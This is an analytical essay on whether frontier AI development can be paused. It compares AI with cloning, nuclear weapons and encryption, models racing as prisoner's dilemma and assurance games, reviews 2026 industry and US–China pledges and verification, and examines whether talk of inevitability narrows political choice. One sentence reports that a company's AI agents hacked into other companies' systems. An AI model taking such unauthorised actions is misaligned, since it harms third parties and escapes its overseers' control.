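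As with Drago's example of the wheel, nobody can refute the claim that bans only delay a technology unless it comes with a date. *Wired*'s cover story gave a date for human cloning, and readers could see that it was wrong. Barnett and colleagues write that cloning might take "many decades, if not centuries" to deliver a meaningful advantage, so perhaps nobody alive today will be able to check. People who believe that societies can refuse a technology for good have a similar problem, since no ban can have lasted forever yet. AI Impacts acknowledges that most of its evidence concerns pauses of about fifty years, which is some evidence about a pause of a hundred years but very little about one of a thousand.

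*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a society that cannot undo a technology once it has developed it. Waiting delays benefits that people want soon, but it leaves them able to stop if they learn in the meantime that the technology is too dangerous. People also learn by building, so a delay can come too early. With hindsight, the paper judges the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments premature, because people had since learned a great deal from more powerful models without significant harm.

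### Which case AI resembles

The table compares the six technologies with the training of the largest AI models. The entries are rough, and those for recombinant DNA refer to 1974.

| Technology | Cost | Visibility of the work | Who could do it | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Modest | Low | Many laboratories | Almost none |
| Recombinant DNA | Low | Low | A small number of laboratories | Unclear |
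| Biological weapons | Moderate | Low | Many states | Disputed |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Fairly high | Dozens of states | Very high |
| Nuclear power | Very high | Very high | Dozens of states | Small |
| Encryption software | Very low | Almost none | Skilled programmers anywhere | High |
| Largest AI models | Very high | Fairly high | A handful of companies | High |

On these measures, training the largest models most resembles building nuclear weapons, because both require expensive plants that are hard to hide. AI may even be easier to control in one way. AI Impacts notes that at several stages of the chip supply chain, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work.

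The comparison with nuclear weapons breaks down because AI equipment has many more civilian uses. Highly enriched uranium has few, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. AI developers also earn money as they go, since each new model brings in customers, whereas a partly built bomb has no military value. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which argues for preparing a global halt, accepts that most earlier cases involved technologies with modest short-term benefits. And if one uncontrolled model could cause a global catastrophe, it would not be enough to limit AI to nine builders, the current number of nuclear-armed states.

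Once a company has trained a model, the better comparison is with encryption. Anyone who obtains the model file can copy it and send it abroad, so a government that waits until a dangerous model exists could face the same problem as the officials who tried to contain PGP. The comparison is imperfect because PGP ran on a home computer, whereas the largest models need many chips to serve many users. Still, it suggests that refusing to train a model would be much easier than recalling one.

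The more encouraging cases differ from AI in other ways. Berg's colleagues could pause because hardly any industry depended on their work yet, while many AI researchers now work for companies with billions of dollars at stake. Cloning had few eager customers. Opponents of nuclear power could point to a particular plant near a particular town, and their neighbours would still have electricity if they won.

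Which case is closest may also change over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen about threefold each year. If chips also provide a third more computing per dollar each year, as in the earlier example, the cost of reaching that level falls fourfold a year. A result that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $1 million in five years, rather than the 24 years it would take with chip improvements alone. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that most AI chips are in American data centres, but that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

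AI Impacts expects better methods to arrive much more slowly during a long pause, because money and talent would move to other industries. That is plausible, but nobody knows how large the slowdown would be. If the cost of AI kept falling at anything like the recent rate, AI would resemble biological weapons more than nuclear ones, and inspectors would have to look for small sites as well as large ones. The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff for about twenty years.

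## Whether competing developers and states can agree to slow down

Developers who all say they want to slow down may keep racing because each secretly prefers to get ahead, or because each fears that the others will. Proof that the others had slowed down would help only in the second case. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a simple model for each case.

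### Two games

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to race or slow down. The table shows one version of this choice, the prisoner's dilemma, with invented numbers for how good each outcome is for one developer. The other developer faces the same table.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 1 |

If its rival slows down, a developer gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If its rival races, the developer gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is better in both cases, so both developers race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed down.

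The assurance game differs only in that the 3 and the 5 have changed places.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 5 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

In an assurance game, a developer prefers a joint slowdown to getting ahead, perhaps because it thinks even the winner might lose control of its AI. It still does better to race if its rival races, so it should do whatever it expects the rival to do. Grace's game about building AI is a prisoner's dilemma when AI carries no risk of disaster, and an assurance game when the risk is 50%. Evidence of danger can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

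If the rival slows with probability p, a developer in the assurance game can expect a payoff of 5p from slowing and 1 + 2p from racing, so it should slow if p is more than a third. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can expect 3p from slowing and 1 + 4p from racing, so racing is better whatever p is.

A developer who believes that the race is inevitable thinks there is no chance that the other developer will slow down. If both developers in an assurance game believe this, both will race, like the five reluctant groups that each built AI because they expected the rest to. If both had put the chance at one half, both would have slowed down. In the prisoner's dilemma, they would have raced whatever they believed, so at most the belief might discourage people from trying to change the payoffs.

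Coordinating a slowdown can still be very hard in an assurance game. Suppose that slowing alone means losing a war, and is worth −10 instead of 0. A developer should then slow only if it is at least 85% sure that its rival will. If it has three rivals that decide independently and are each 90% likely to slow, the chance that all three slow is only about 73%, which is below that threshold.

Cooperation is also possible in a prisoner's dilemma, because a government can change the payoffs. If it fines developers 3 units for racing, racing is worth 2 against a slow rival and −2 against a fast one, and slowing is better in both cases. Nobody can fine the United States or China like this, but two states that face the same choice every year can each threaten to resume racing if the other cheats. A state that cheats gets 5 in the first year and 1 in each later year, while each state gets 3 every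 year if both keep the agreement. After three years, cheating has yielded a total of 7, compared with 9 for cooperating. The threat fails if a one-year lead settles the contest permanently, as some people expect with AI, or if neither state can tell whether the other has cheated.

### What the companies promised

Axios reported that on 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that the following Monday OpenAI proposed an international organization that could, among other things, help countries slow frontier development together.

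The "Pacing the Frontier" letter came out on 28 July with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon passed 1,200. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and, as Fortune (2026) reported, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. An early tally quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counted 546 signers from Anthropic (roughly 10% of its employees), 350 from OpenAI (roughly 3%) and 199 from Google (roughly 2%). Elon Musk's xAI was notably absent. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language.

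The signers asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible later, but none of them promised to slow down, and some were unsure whether anyone would need the tools. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know "whether or when" it might be necessary to slow AI, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan. Asking for no promise helped the organizers collect signatures, but it also makes the signatures weak evidence about which game the companies are in, because a developer that fully intended to race could still support creating tools it might never have to use. Nate Soares of MIRI, who wanted much blunter language about extinction, called the statement "softpedaling".

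On 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown in capability gains. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) collected the replies in *The men building AI want us to fear it*. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Hassabis thought the essay "points towards the right path forward". Such public agreement among the leaders of rival companies was unusual, but none of these remarks included a date, a rate of progress or a limit on training that anyone could hold them to.

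*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that Altman had told OpenAI employees the company was considering slowing down, and that it had just delayed its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards. Pachocki had recently written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In a passage quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies had shared safety standards. By early December, however, customers were already using a later version of Astra.

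On 29 September the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using President Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described the four layers of control that they agreed a company training frontier models should have:

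- Controls on the model during training and deployment, covering dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
- An independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord mentions that laws might eventually make sense, but it creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

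None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. The outside auditors who check a company's safety controls could later also check whether it had kept a promise to slow down. But under the accord they report to the company's own board rather than to its rivals, who need this information in an assurance game.

### What the governments promised

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted nearly identical statements from the two governments. The governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in or by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count, or what each side would tell the other.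 The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement called it AI.

A hotline would be valuable because it can stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not require either government to restrain its developers or let anyone check what they are doing. A week after the visit, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

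Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement. Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how it would work.

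The understanding is broader than the one President Joe Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it concerns how armies use AI, so a country could comply without training more capable models any more slowly. Bessent said that it had nothing to do with competition, and that American labs needed to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

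### Which game 2026 resembles

Axios called the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because any lab or country that slows alone risks defeat. That risk exists in both games. Determining which game applies requires knowing what a developer would do if it were sure that its rivals had slowed, and in 2026 no developer was sure of that.

The rapid pace of releases does not show whether a developer sincerely wants to slow down. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, two months after Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call. The testing company Artificial Analysis noted that it was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. A company that only pretended to want a slowdown would release models at this pace, but so would one that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown and expected its rivals to carry on. Google had probably also done much of the work on these models before September.

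Cases where a company held back alone are more informative. OpenAI paused its own training after its agents hacked into other companies in July, and it later delayed Astra. Anthropic announced its six-week delay in November. In both tables, slowing while others race is a mistake. Either these companies expected a short delay to do them little harm, or they thought a security failure would hurt them more. The tables leave out the harm that a developer can do to itself by rushing. That risk gives it some reason to be careful whatever its rivals do, but only enough to justify a short delay.

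Money makes the prisoner's dilemma more likely. Basu reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its stock market flotation set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that kept going while its rivals waited could win a large share of a very valuable market. Politicians also have reason to fear a slowdown, because Axios estimated that about 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI. Altman said OpenAI would delay its flotation until it could "make confident safety decisions", but it was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

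Yet a joint slowdown could be profitable too. Companies would spend less on training and could sell each model for longer before a better one replaced it. Competition law exists partly to prevent such agreements between rivals. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, expected antitrust problems.

Axios reported in December that Sacks called Amodei's November plan for legislation "regulatory capture", meaning that companies have shaped the rules meant to govern them to suit themselves. If leading developers want a slowdown because it would protect their position, they prefer it to a race, and they are in an assurance game for selfish reasons. The charge is a good reason to examine the rules closely, but not to think that the companies would break them.

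Whether the charge is fair depends on the rule. Expensive tests that every developer had to pass would hurt newcomers most and would fit Sacks's description. Amodei also proposed a compulsory wait before a much stronger model can help build the next one. That would mainly hold back the leading companies and give others time to catch up.

Statements by the companies' leaders, including Hassabis's remark in January about a joint pause, fit the assurance game better. But they are only statements, and one large developer that preferred to get ahead could undermine an agreement among the others. American companies are all under the same government, however, and a law that penalized racing heavily enough would work in either game.

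The US and Chinese governments seem closer to being in a prisoner's dilemma. According to Berkowitz, Trump has described beating China as the chief goal of the AI race. If Trump means it, the White House would see a Chinese slowdown as a chance to get further ahead. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasted Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, with Xi, who said the technology must develop under human control. But Xi's position is easier to take, since a country that is behind gains from any slowdown by the leading country, whatever it would do if it were ahead. Trump's view could also change. A serious accident might persuade an American president that winning the race was dangerous, which would weaken the US incentive to keep racing.

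### Checking that the other side has slowed

How hard an agreement would be to verify depends on what it limits. A limit on releases would be the easiest to verify, because a company cannot sell a new model without people noticing. But it would not cover models that companies use only internally. The July letter was mainly about automated AI development, in which AI does the research that leads to its successors, and most of that happens inside the companies.

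Large training runs leave physical traces. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. Inspectors could use their records and those of chip designers such as Nvidia to estimate how many AI chips exist and who first bought them. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips needs well over 100 megawatts of electricity, about as much as a small city, and satellites can photograph its buildings and cooling equipment.

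Inspectors would not have to find every chip. Suppose an agreement banned any training run that needed more computing than 100,000 chips could do in three months. A hidden site with 5,000 chips would take five years to do that much. Better training methods would shorten that time. If the computation needed to reach a given capability kept falling by two-thirds each year, as it has recently, the site's owner could wait two years and then reach the same capability in less than seven months. The agreement would therefore have to keep lowering its limit.

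Even when inspectors know where the chips are, they may not be able to tell training from ordinary commercial work. They would need people inside the company, such as the evaluators Amodei proposed, or reliable records from the chips. Improvements in training methods are even harder to detect, because a better method may be only a few pages of code, which satellite images would not show.

The gap in computing power between the United States and China affects whether they can agree to slow down. On 6 November the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. The comparison covers only two sites, and Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries, so the overall gap may be different.

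A gap of this size makes it safer for the United States to slow down. If China broke an agreement using a site like Horinger, the Americans would probably have months to find out and respond. China would have much less time if an American company broke the agreement, so it would need inspections more, and most of the sites to inspect would be in the United States. American companies would have to let foreign or international inspectors into buildings that contain their most valuable secrets. China might also object that an agreement to stay at current levels would lock in the American lead, much as the Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan.

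American export controls help preserve the gap, but they may make verification harder later. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, its second-tier AI chip, is the most advanced one that China can buy with a licence. In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of rented chips in overseas data centres. Bessent also said that China had ordered few H200s "as they try to build out their own chip stack", and he thought China was probably many years behind. If China eventually makes enough good chips of its own, inspectors will learn much less from the records of ASML, TSMC and Nvidia. Governments that want to use those records in an agreement have a reason to negotiate before then.

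### Who sets the pace

Five days after Amodei's September essay, Karpf objected that readers also had to ask who should set the pace of frontier AI development, a question as political as whether to slow down. Karpf thought Amodei was probably sincere, but argued that the essay's proposals all benefited Anthropic and that Anthropic could revise any that got in its way.

Karpf's main example was the plan to place outside evaluators inside each company. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replied that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without such a requirement and the threat of fines, Karpf argued, the evaluators would either earn as much as the company's engineers, with money from the company's investors, or earn far less and eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compared the arrangement to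 Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at Enron, the energy company that was paying it.

The argument about pay is weaker than it seems, because bank supervisors also earn less than bankers and often go to work for banks. The argument about legal power is stronger, because an auditor who can appeal only to the company's own board can do little if the board decides to carry on. This argument also applies to the White House accord.

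Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI and signed the July letter, said the company's position was that "democratic processes" should decide the pace of AI development rather than individual labs. Wolfe wanted developers to disclose more about their training and internal use of models first, because voters and politicians cannot decide without that information. In November, Amodei proposed legally requiring labs to admit evaluators and giving the government power to block risky training. This would supply the legal force that Karpf found missing in September, although the head of a leading developer would still have written the first draft of the rules.

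Karpf would rather start with powers that the government already has. Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, had recently said that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. An advantage of this approach is that the industry did not design it. But liability works best when the company can afford to pay for the harm and someone survives to sue, so it might make a developer more careful with a chatbot but would be much less useful against a catastrophe.

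Karpf and Sacks both suspect Amodei of proposing rules that suit Anthropic, but Karpf wants the government to have more control over the companies, while Sacks welcomed an accord that lets them police themselves. If politicians have to settle this, they may not hear much from voters. Sloan thought the pace of AI research was an issue with "absolutely no political red meat", because questions about alignment and control are so abstract. Data centres are less abstract, and residents who oppose one nearby were campaigning against the AI build-out well before the companies' leaders began to talk about pacing it.

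## Whether talk of inevitability narrows political choice

Voters and politicians can decide how fast AI should develop only if they think the decision is theirs to make. Critics of the industry such as O'Sullivan suspect that constant talk of inevitability has persuaded many voters and politicians that it is not.

Talk of inevitability could narrow people's choices in several ways. Suppose a city council has to decide whether to allow driverless taxis, and the taxi company keeps saying that every city will soon have them. Residents who dislike the idea may become resigned and stay away from the public meeting because they think they have already lost. Investors may believe the company and lend it enough to put taxis in most cities, which would help make the forecast true. Or the council may spend the whole meeting on parking, insurance and fares without anyone asking whether to allow the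 taxis at all. This is foreclosure, the removal of an option from political consideration without an argument against it.

Each of these would leave different evidence. Resignation would show up in what people believe and do, and a self-fulfilling forecast in where money and talent go. Foreclosure is harder to find because a debate that never happened leaves no record. It is also easy to confuse with the defeat of a proposal, since the taxis arrive in both cases. A council that debated a ban and voted it down for good reasons has not foreclosed anything.

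### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

Some sociologists study how expectations about a technology affect its development. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) summarizes their finding that promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true.

The best-known example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year, and predicted that this would continue for at least ten years. In 1975 he revised his prediction to a doubling every two years, and the industry roughly kept to that rate for decades.

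Each new generation of chips needs new printing machines, chemicals, design software and a new factory, which different companies supply. These suppliers have to coordinate, because one that is ready two years early has no customers and one that is two years late may have lost them. From the early 1990s the American chip industry published a shared roadmap, later an international one, that set out what each generation would require and when. Companies spent heavily to meet those dates because they expected their rivals to meet them. Moore came to call his law more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

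However, expectations alone were not enough to make a forecast come true. In the early 2000s Intel expected its processors to reach 10 gigahertz, but chips at such speeds ran too hot, and most processors today run at about half that speed or less. The US Atomic Energy Commission's forecast for nuclear power also failed, even though it had the government's authority.

A confident forecast can help bring about what it predicts. In a hypothetical case, ten investors can each put $1 billion into a training run that needs all ten of them. Each gets $3 billion back if all ten invest and the model works, and otherwise loses the whole stake. If a funded model is certain to work, an investor should join when the chance that the other nine will join is above one third. A forecast that raises everyone's estimate of that chance from 20% to 50% therefore gets the model built, and the investors have no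 reason to regret it. This is an assurance game, with investors in place of developers.

But if the model has only a 30% chance of working even with full funding, an investor would get back on average $0.9 billion for every $1 billion invested, even if it were certain that the others would invest. A forecast could then raise the money only by misleading investors about the technology, and the model would still probably fail.

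AI closely resembles the chip industry in that developers, chip makers and power companies all have to commit money years ahead. It is much less clear that talk of inevitability, rather than the hope of profit, persuades them to do so. Railways spread across Britain after the 1840s, yet many people who invested during that decade's boom lost their money. An investor who thinks AI is inevitable still has to ask which companies will profit from it.

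The chip roadmap could also be a model for slowing AI development. If a public schedule can get rival companies to reach a milestone together at an early date, another schedule might get them to reach it together later. The compulsory wait that Amodei proposed in November would work somewhat like this. A slow schedule would need enforcement, though, because an AI developer might gain by getting ahead of it, whereas chip makers gained by keeping up with theirs.

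### The genie in the Senate

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for the effects of such ideas on legislators. Leach studied six hearings on AI oversight that a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024, where 21 people gave 15 hours of testimony. Leach classified the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of one to six lines into themes and wrote memos on the shared understandings of AI that emerged.

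Leach found that senators took up three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies' AI advances American values. William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, told the senators, "The AI genie is already out of the bottle." Senator Cory Booker said that "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of the pause that experts had called for, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared AI development to a gold rush with no rules and hardly any law enforcers.

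According to Leach, the logic of inevitability had "a direct impact" on how senators saw their role. The method cannot show this, because it identifies only what people said, not what changed their minds. The order of the hearings also fits poorly with the idea that senators borrowed these beliefs from the witnesses. Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing, in May 2023, four months before Dally did at the third. Booker may have picked up the phrase from someone else in the industry, but it is an old cliché that he could have heard elsewhere.

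Leach does not report how often each theme came up, or whether a second reader would have sorted the passages the same way. Readers therefore can't tell whether the remarks about genies were typical of the 15 hours of testimony. A minor inconsistency is that Leach counts sixteen participants, ten of them from industry, but the list of witnesses has 21 names.

Dally's remark was also only about algorithms that researchers had already published and software that anyone could send abroad. It is a fair point about existing models, as the government's failure to contain encryption in the 1990s suggests. But it doesn't show that nobody can limit the training of larger models, which requires huge numbers of chips. Dally's company sold most of those chips, and the US government already restricted their export.

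Blumenthal's remark matters most for Leach's argument, but it doesn't necessarily mean that a pause is impossible. When he said that a pause won't happen, he may have meant only that Congress wouldn't vote for one or that the companies wouldn't agree to it. He also seems to want more law enforcers, since he complained that the gold rush has too few.

Blumenthal's later actions fit this reading. In September 2023, six weeks after the remark, he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published a framework for an AI law. It called for an independent body that would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and could audit them. This body could stop a company from developing a model by refusing it a licence. In 2025 the two senators introduced a bill to keep the most advanced models off the market until their developers had taken part in a federal testing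 programme. Both proposals are hard to reconcile with Leach's claim that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to conclude that legislation to slow or meaningfully shape AI would not happen.

At the first hearing, Altman had already suggested an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. Leach nevertheless presents him as unwilling to consider limits on the companies' power. One could doubt how much Altman wanted such an agency, but the idea was on the agenda.

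Leach has a better case about the pause itself. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the three witnesses at the hearing where Blumenthal spoke, had signed the letter that called for one. Blumenthal responded to the idea with a prediction and didn't say whether a pause would be good or bad. As a senator, he could also affect the result. If enough senators expect a pause to fail, none of them will draft a bill for one, and it will fail.

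### Two essays by chief executives

Barkett studied the people doing the talking. *The Compulsory Imaginary* compares Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, an essay of about a thousand words from September 2024, with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about ten times as long and appeared the following month. Barkett found the same four rhetorical moves in both:

- Self-exemption. The writer disowns the role of prophet and then prophesies. Amodei criticized AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, before forecasting the end of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan.
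- Teleological naturalization. The writer presents AGI as the next stage of history, and not as the result of decisions by particular companies and investors. Altman listed the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, and put the "Intelligence Age" next.
- Qualified acknowledgment. The writer admits a risk and at once outweighs it with a benefit. Altman conceded that the story would not be entirely positive, but added that "the upside is so tremendous" that people owed it to themselves to work out how to handle the risks.
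- Implicit indispensability. The company seems necessary to the good future, though the writer hardly mentions it as a business. Anthropic appears twice in Amodei's essay.

Barkett argues that together these moves close off other futures, such as one in which AGI comes more slowly or under different institutions. Such futures "are not argued against. They simply do not appear." Something similar happens when the council never asks whether to allow the taxis.

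Barkett admits that close reading cannot show how readers respond, and describes the essays as attempts to establish a vision, not as proof that the attempts succeeded. Some of the readings are also strained. Altman wrote that the path to the Intelligence Age is "paved with compute, energy, and human will", and an outcome that depends on human will is not inevitable. Barkett also treats a passage by Amodei as teleological, but it is about democracy and the rule of law, and Amodei hedged it with "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Amodei's statement in the same essay that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable" is a clearer example.

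The similarity between the essays interests Barkett because rival companies normally try to sound different. If both leaders make the same rhetorical moves, their companies' position may be the cause. But Altman and Amodei worked together at OpenAI until 2020 and belonged to the same circles. Barkett accepts that imitation and shared market pressures may explain part of the similarity. A comparison with essays by people who had as much to sell but did not claim to be building AGI would help to separate these explanations.

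An option that an essay leaves out can also still be part of political debate. A thousand-word essay omits most of what could be said about its subject, and campaigners had been calling for a pause since March 2023. Amodei himself argued against stopping in January 2026, giving reasons that anyone could dispute, and by September he was calling for a slowdown. If his 2024 essay did help to keep that option out of public discussion, the effect did not last. Barkett could reply that this proves the point about authority, since the heads of rival companies publicly discussed slowing down only after one of their peers had raised it. Musk is an exception, because he had signed the 2023 letter.

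In Washington, competition with China may do more to keep restraint off the agenda than any theory of history. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country will become more secure by dismantling safety oversight in order to dominate AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Opponents can answer the claim that regulation would hand China the lead by asking how large the lead is or what the regulation would cost. The claim closes off political choices only when mentioning China is enough to end the discussion.

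### What surveys show

American voters seem to care less about the AI race than their politicians do. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found in an April survey that most voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might then take the lead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reported that 43% of Americans thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI.

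Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, despite talk of its inevitability. In a poll that ended on 1 June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 65% held this view, while 1% thought AI was advancing too slowly. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had put the figures at 63% and 2%.

But people can be both unhappy about AI development and resigned to it. A poll of about 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute found that 64% wanted an immediate pause in the development of advanced AI, while about half expected companies to develop it quickly with minimal safeguards. If exactly half did, at least 14% of the sample, and possibly as much as 50%, wanted a pause while expecting fast development. So expecting fast development doesn't stop everyone from wanting a pause, though it might still stop those who want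 one from writing to a legislator.

### Experiments that come close

Surveys cannot show whether believing that AI is inevitable makes people support regulation less. People who distrust government, for instance, might be more likely to think that nobody will control AI and less likely to support new rules, without either opinion causing the other. An experiment could test this by giving randomly chosen people a text that calls AI inevitable. Nobody seems to have run one, although several experiments have tested related messages.

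In the largest study, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some participants read a statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, while a control group read none. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. An optimistic statement predicting higher productivity and new jobs lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points, while a pessimistic one raised it by 6.7 points and a balanced one raised it by 4.0.

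These results show that a few paragraphs can slightly shift opinion about AI policy. They reveal little about the effect of calling AI inevitable, because no participant read that AI was coming and that politicians could do nothing about it. All the politicians promised to do something. Even the pessimist, who expected fewer jobs and worse conditions, promised policies to protect workers.

Battiston and colleagues also offered participants real petitions on the website Change.org. Almost 43% of them said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% did. Anyone studying resignation would need to measure both intentions and actions, since talk of inevitability might make people less likely to act on their opinions without changing those opinions.

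Another pair of experiments suggests that people's willingness to act politically can change separately from their opinions. For *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026), Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs told 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States either that AI replaces jobs or that it creates them. Those told that it replaces jobs were less willing to engage politically with its future development. Battiston's pessimistic statement also predicted job losses, yet it made people want more intervention. The findings are compatible, because a person can want politicians to act and feel less inclined to take part. In a statement published by LMU Munich (2026), Granulo suggested that telling people AI's future "is not predetermined" might help. That idea is worth testing, but the two experiments compared only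 messages about jobs.

Other messages have had mixed effects. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*) found in an experiment with 2,142 Americans that good news about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulating AI. In a June 2018 experiment with 2,000 Americans, Zhang and Dafoe (2019, *Artificial Intelligence*) tested several messages about an AI arms race with China. Most had little effect, except for a warning about the dangers of such a race, which reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI.

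### The missing experiment

The experiment would need several versions of one short article about advanced AI, each describing the same benefits and dangers. One version would make the strong inevitability claim, and another would make the conditional claim, with countries as the actors. A third would describe technologies that societies have refused, and a control group would read about something else. *Wired to fail?* (2026) describes a similar planned experiment on climate change, in which some people read that human psychology makes inaction unavoidable, others read about successful climate campaigns, and a control group reads an unrelated text.

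Afterwards, participants would say whether they favoured a slowdown, a ban on certain kinds of AI, or safety rules that let development continue. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which used a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults, has suitable questions on slowdowns and bans. Participants would also say whether they thought such measures could work, and would get a chance to sign a real petition.

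If talk of inevitability causes resignation, the strong claim should reduce people's belief that a slowdown could work, and their willingness to sign, more than it reduces their wish for one. Support for safety rules might rise, because people who think they can't stop something often want to make it safer. The conditional claim could instead lower support for a national slowdown but raise support for a treaty. An experiment that used the word "inevitable" without distinguishing the claims might find no effect because these changes cancelled out.

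If 64% of the control group wanted intervention and the article lowered that to 61%, researchers would need roughly 4,000 people in each group, or 16,000 across four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, reading one article is a weak substitute for hearing the same message for years, so finding no effect would not rule out one that builds slowly.

Asking people whether they support a pause is a poor way to test whether talk of inevitability keeps them from considering one, because the question itself suggests it. It would be better to ask an open question, such as what the government should do about AI, and count how many people mention stopping or slowing it unprompted. Researchers could put the same question to legislators, whose agenda matters more.

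### The laws that passed anyway

Talk of inevitability has not kept AI regulation entirely off the political agenda. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, California and New York passed laws on frontier developers in 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years, although the measure's supporters had warned that a patchwork of state laws would help China.

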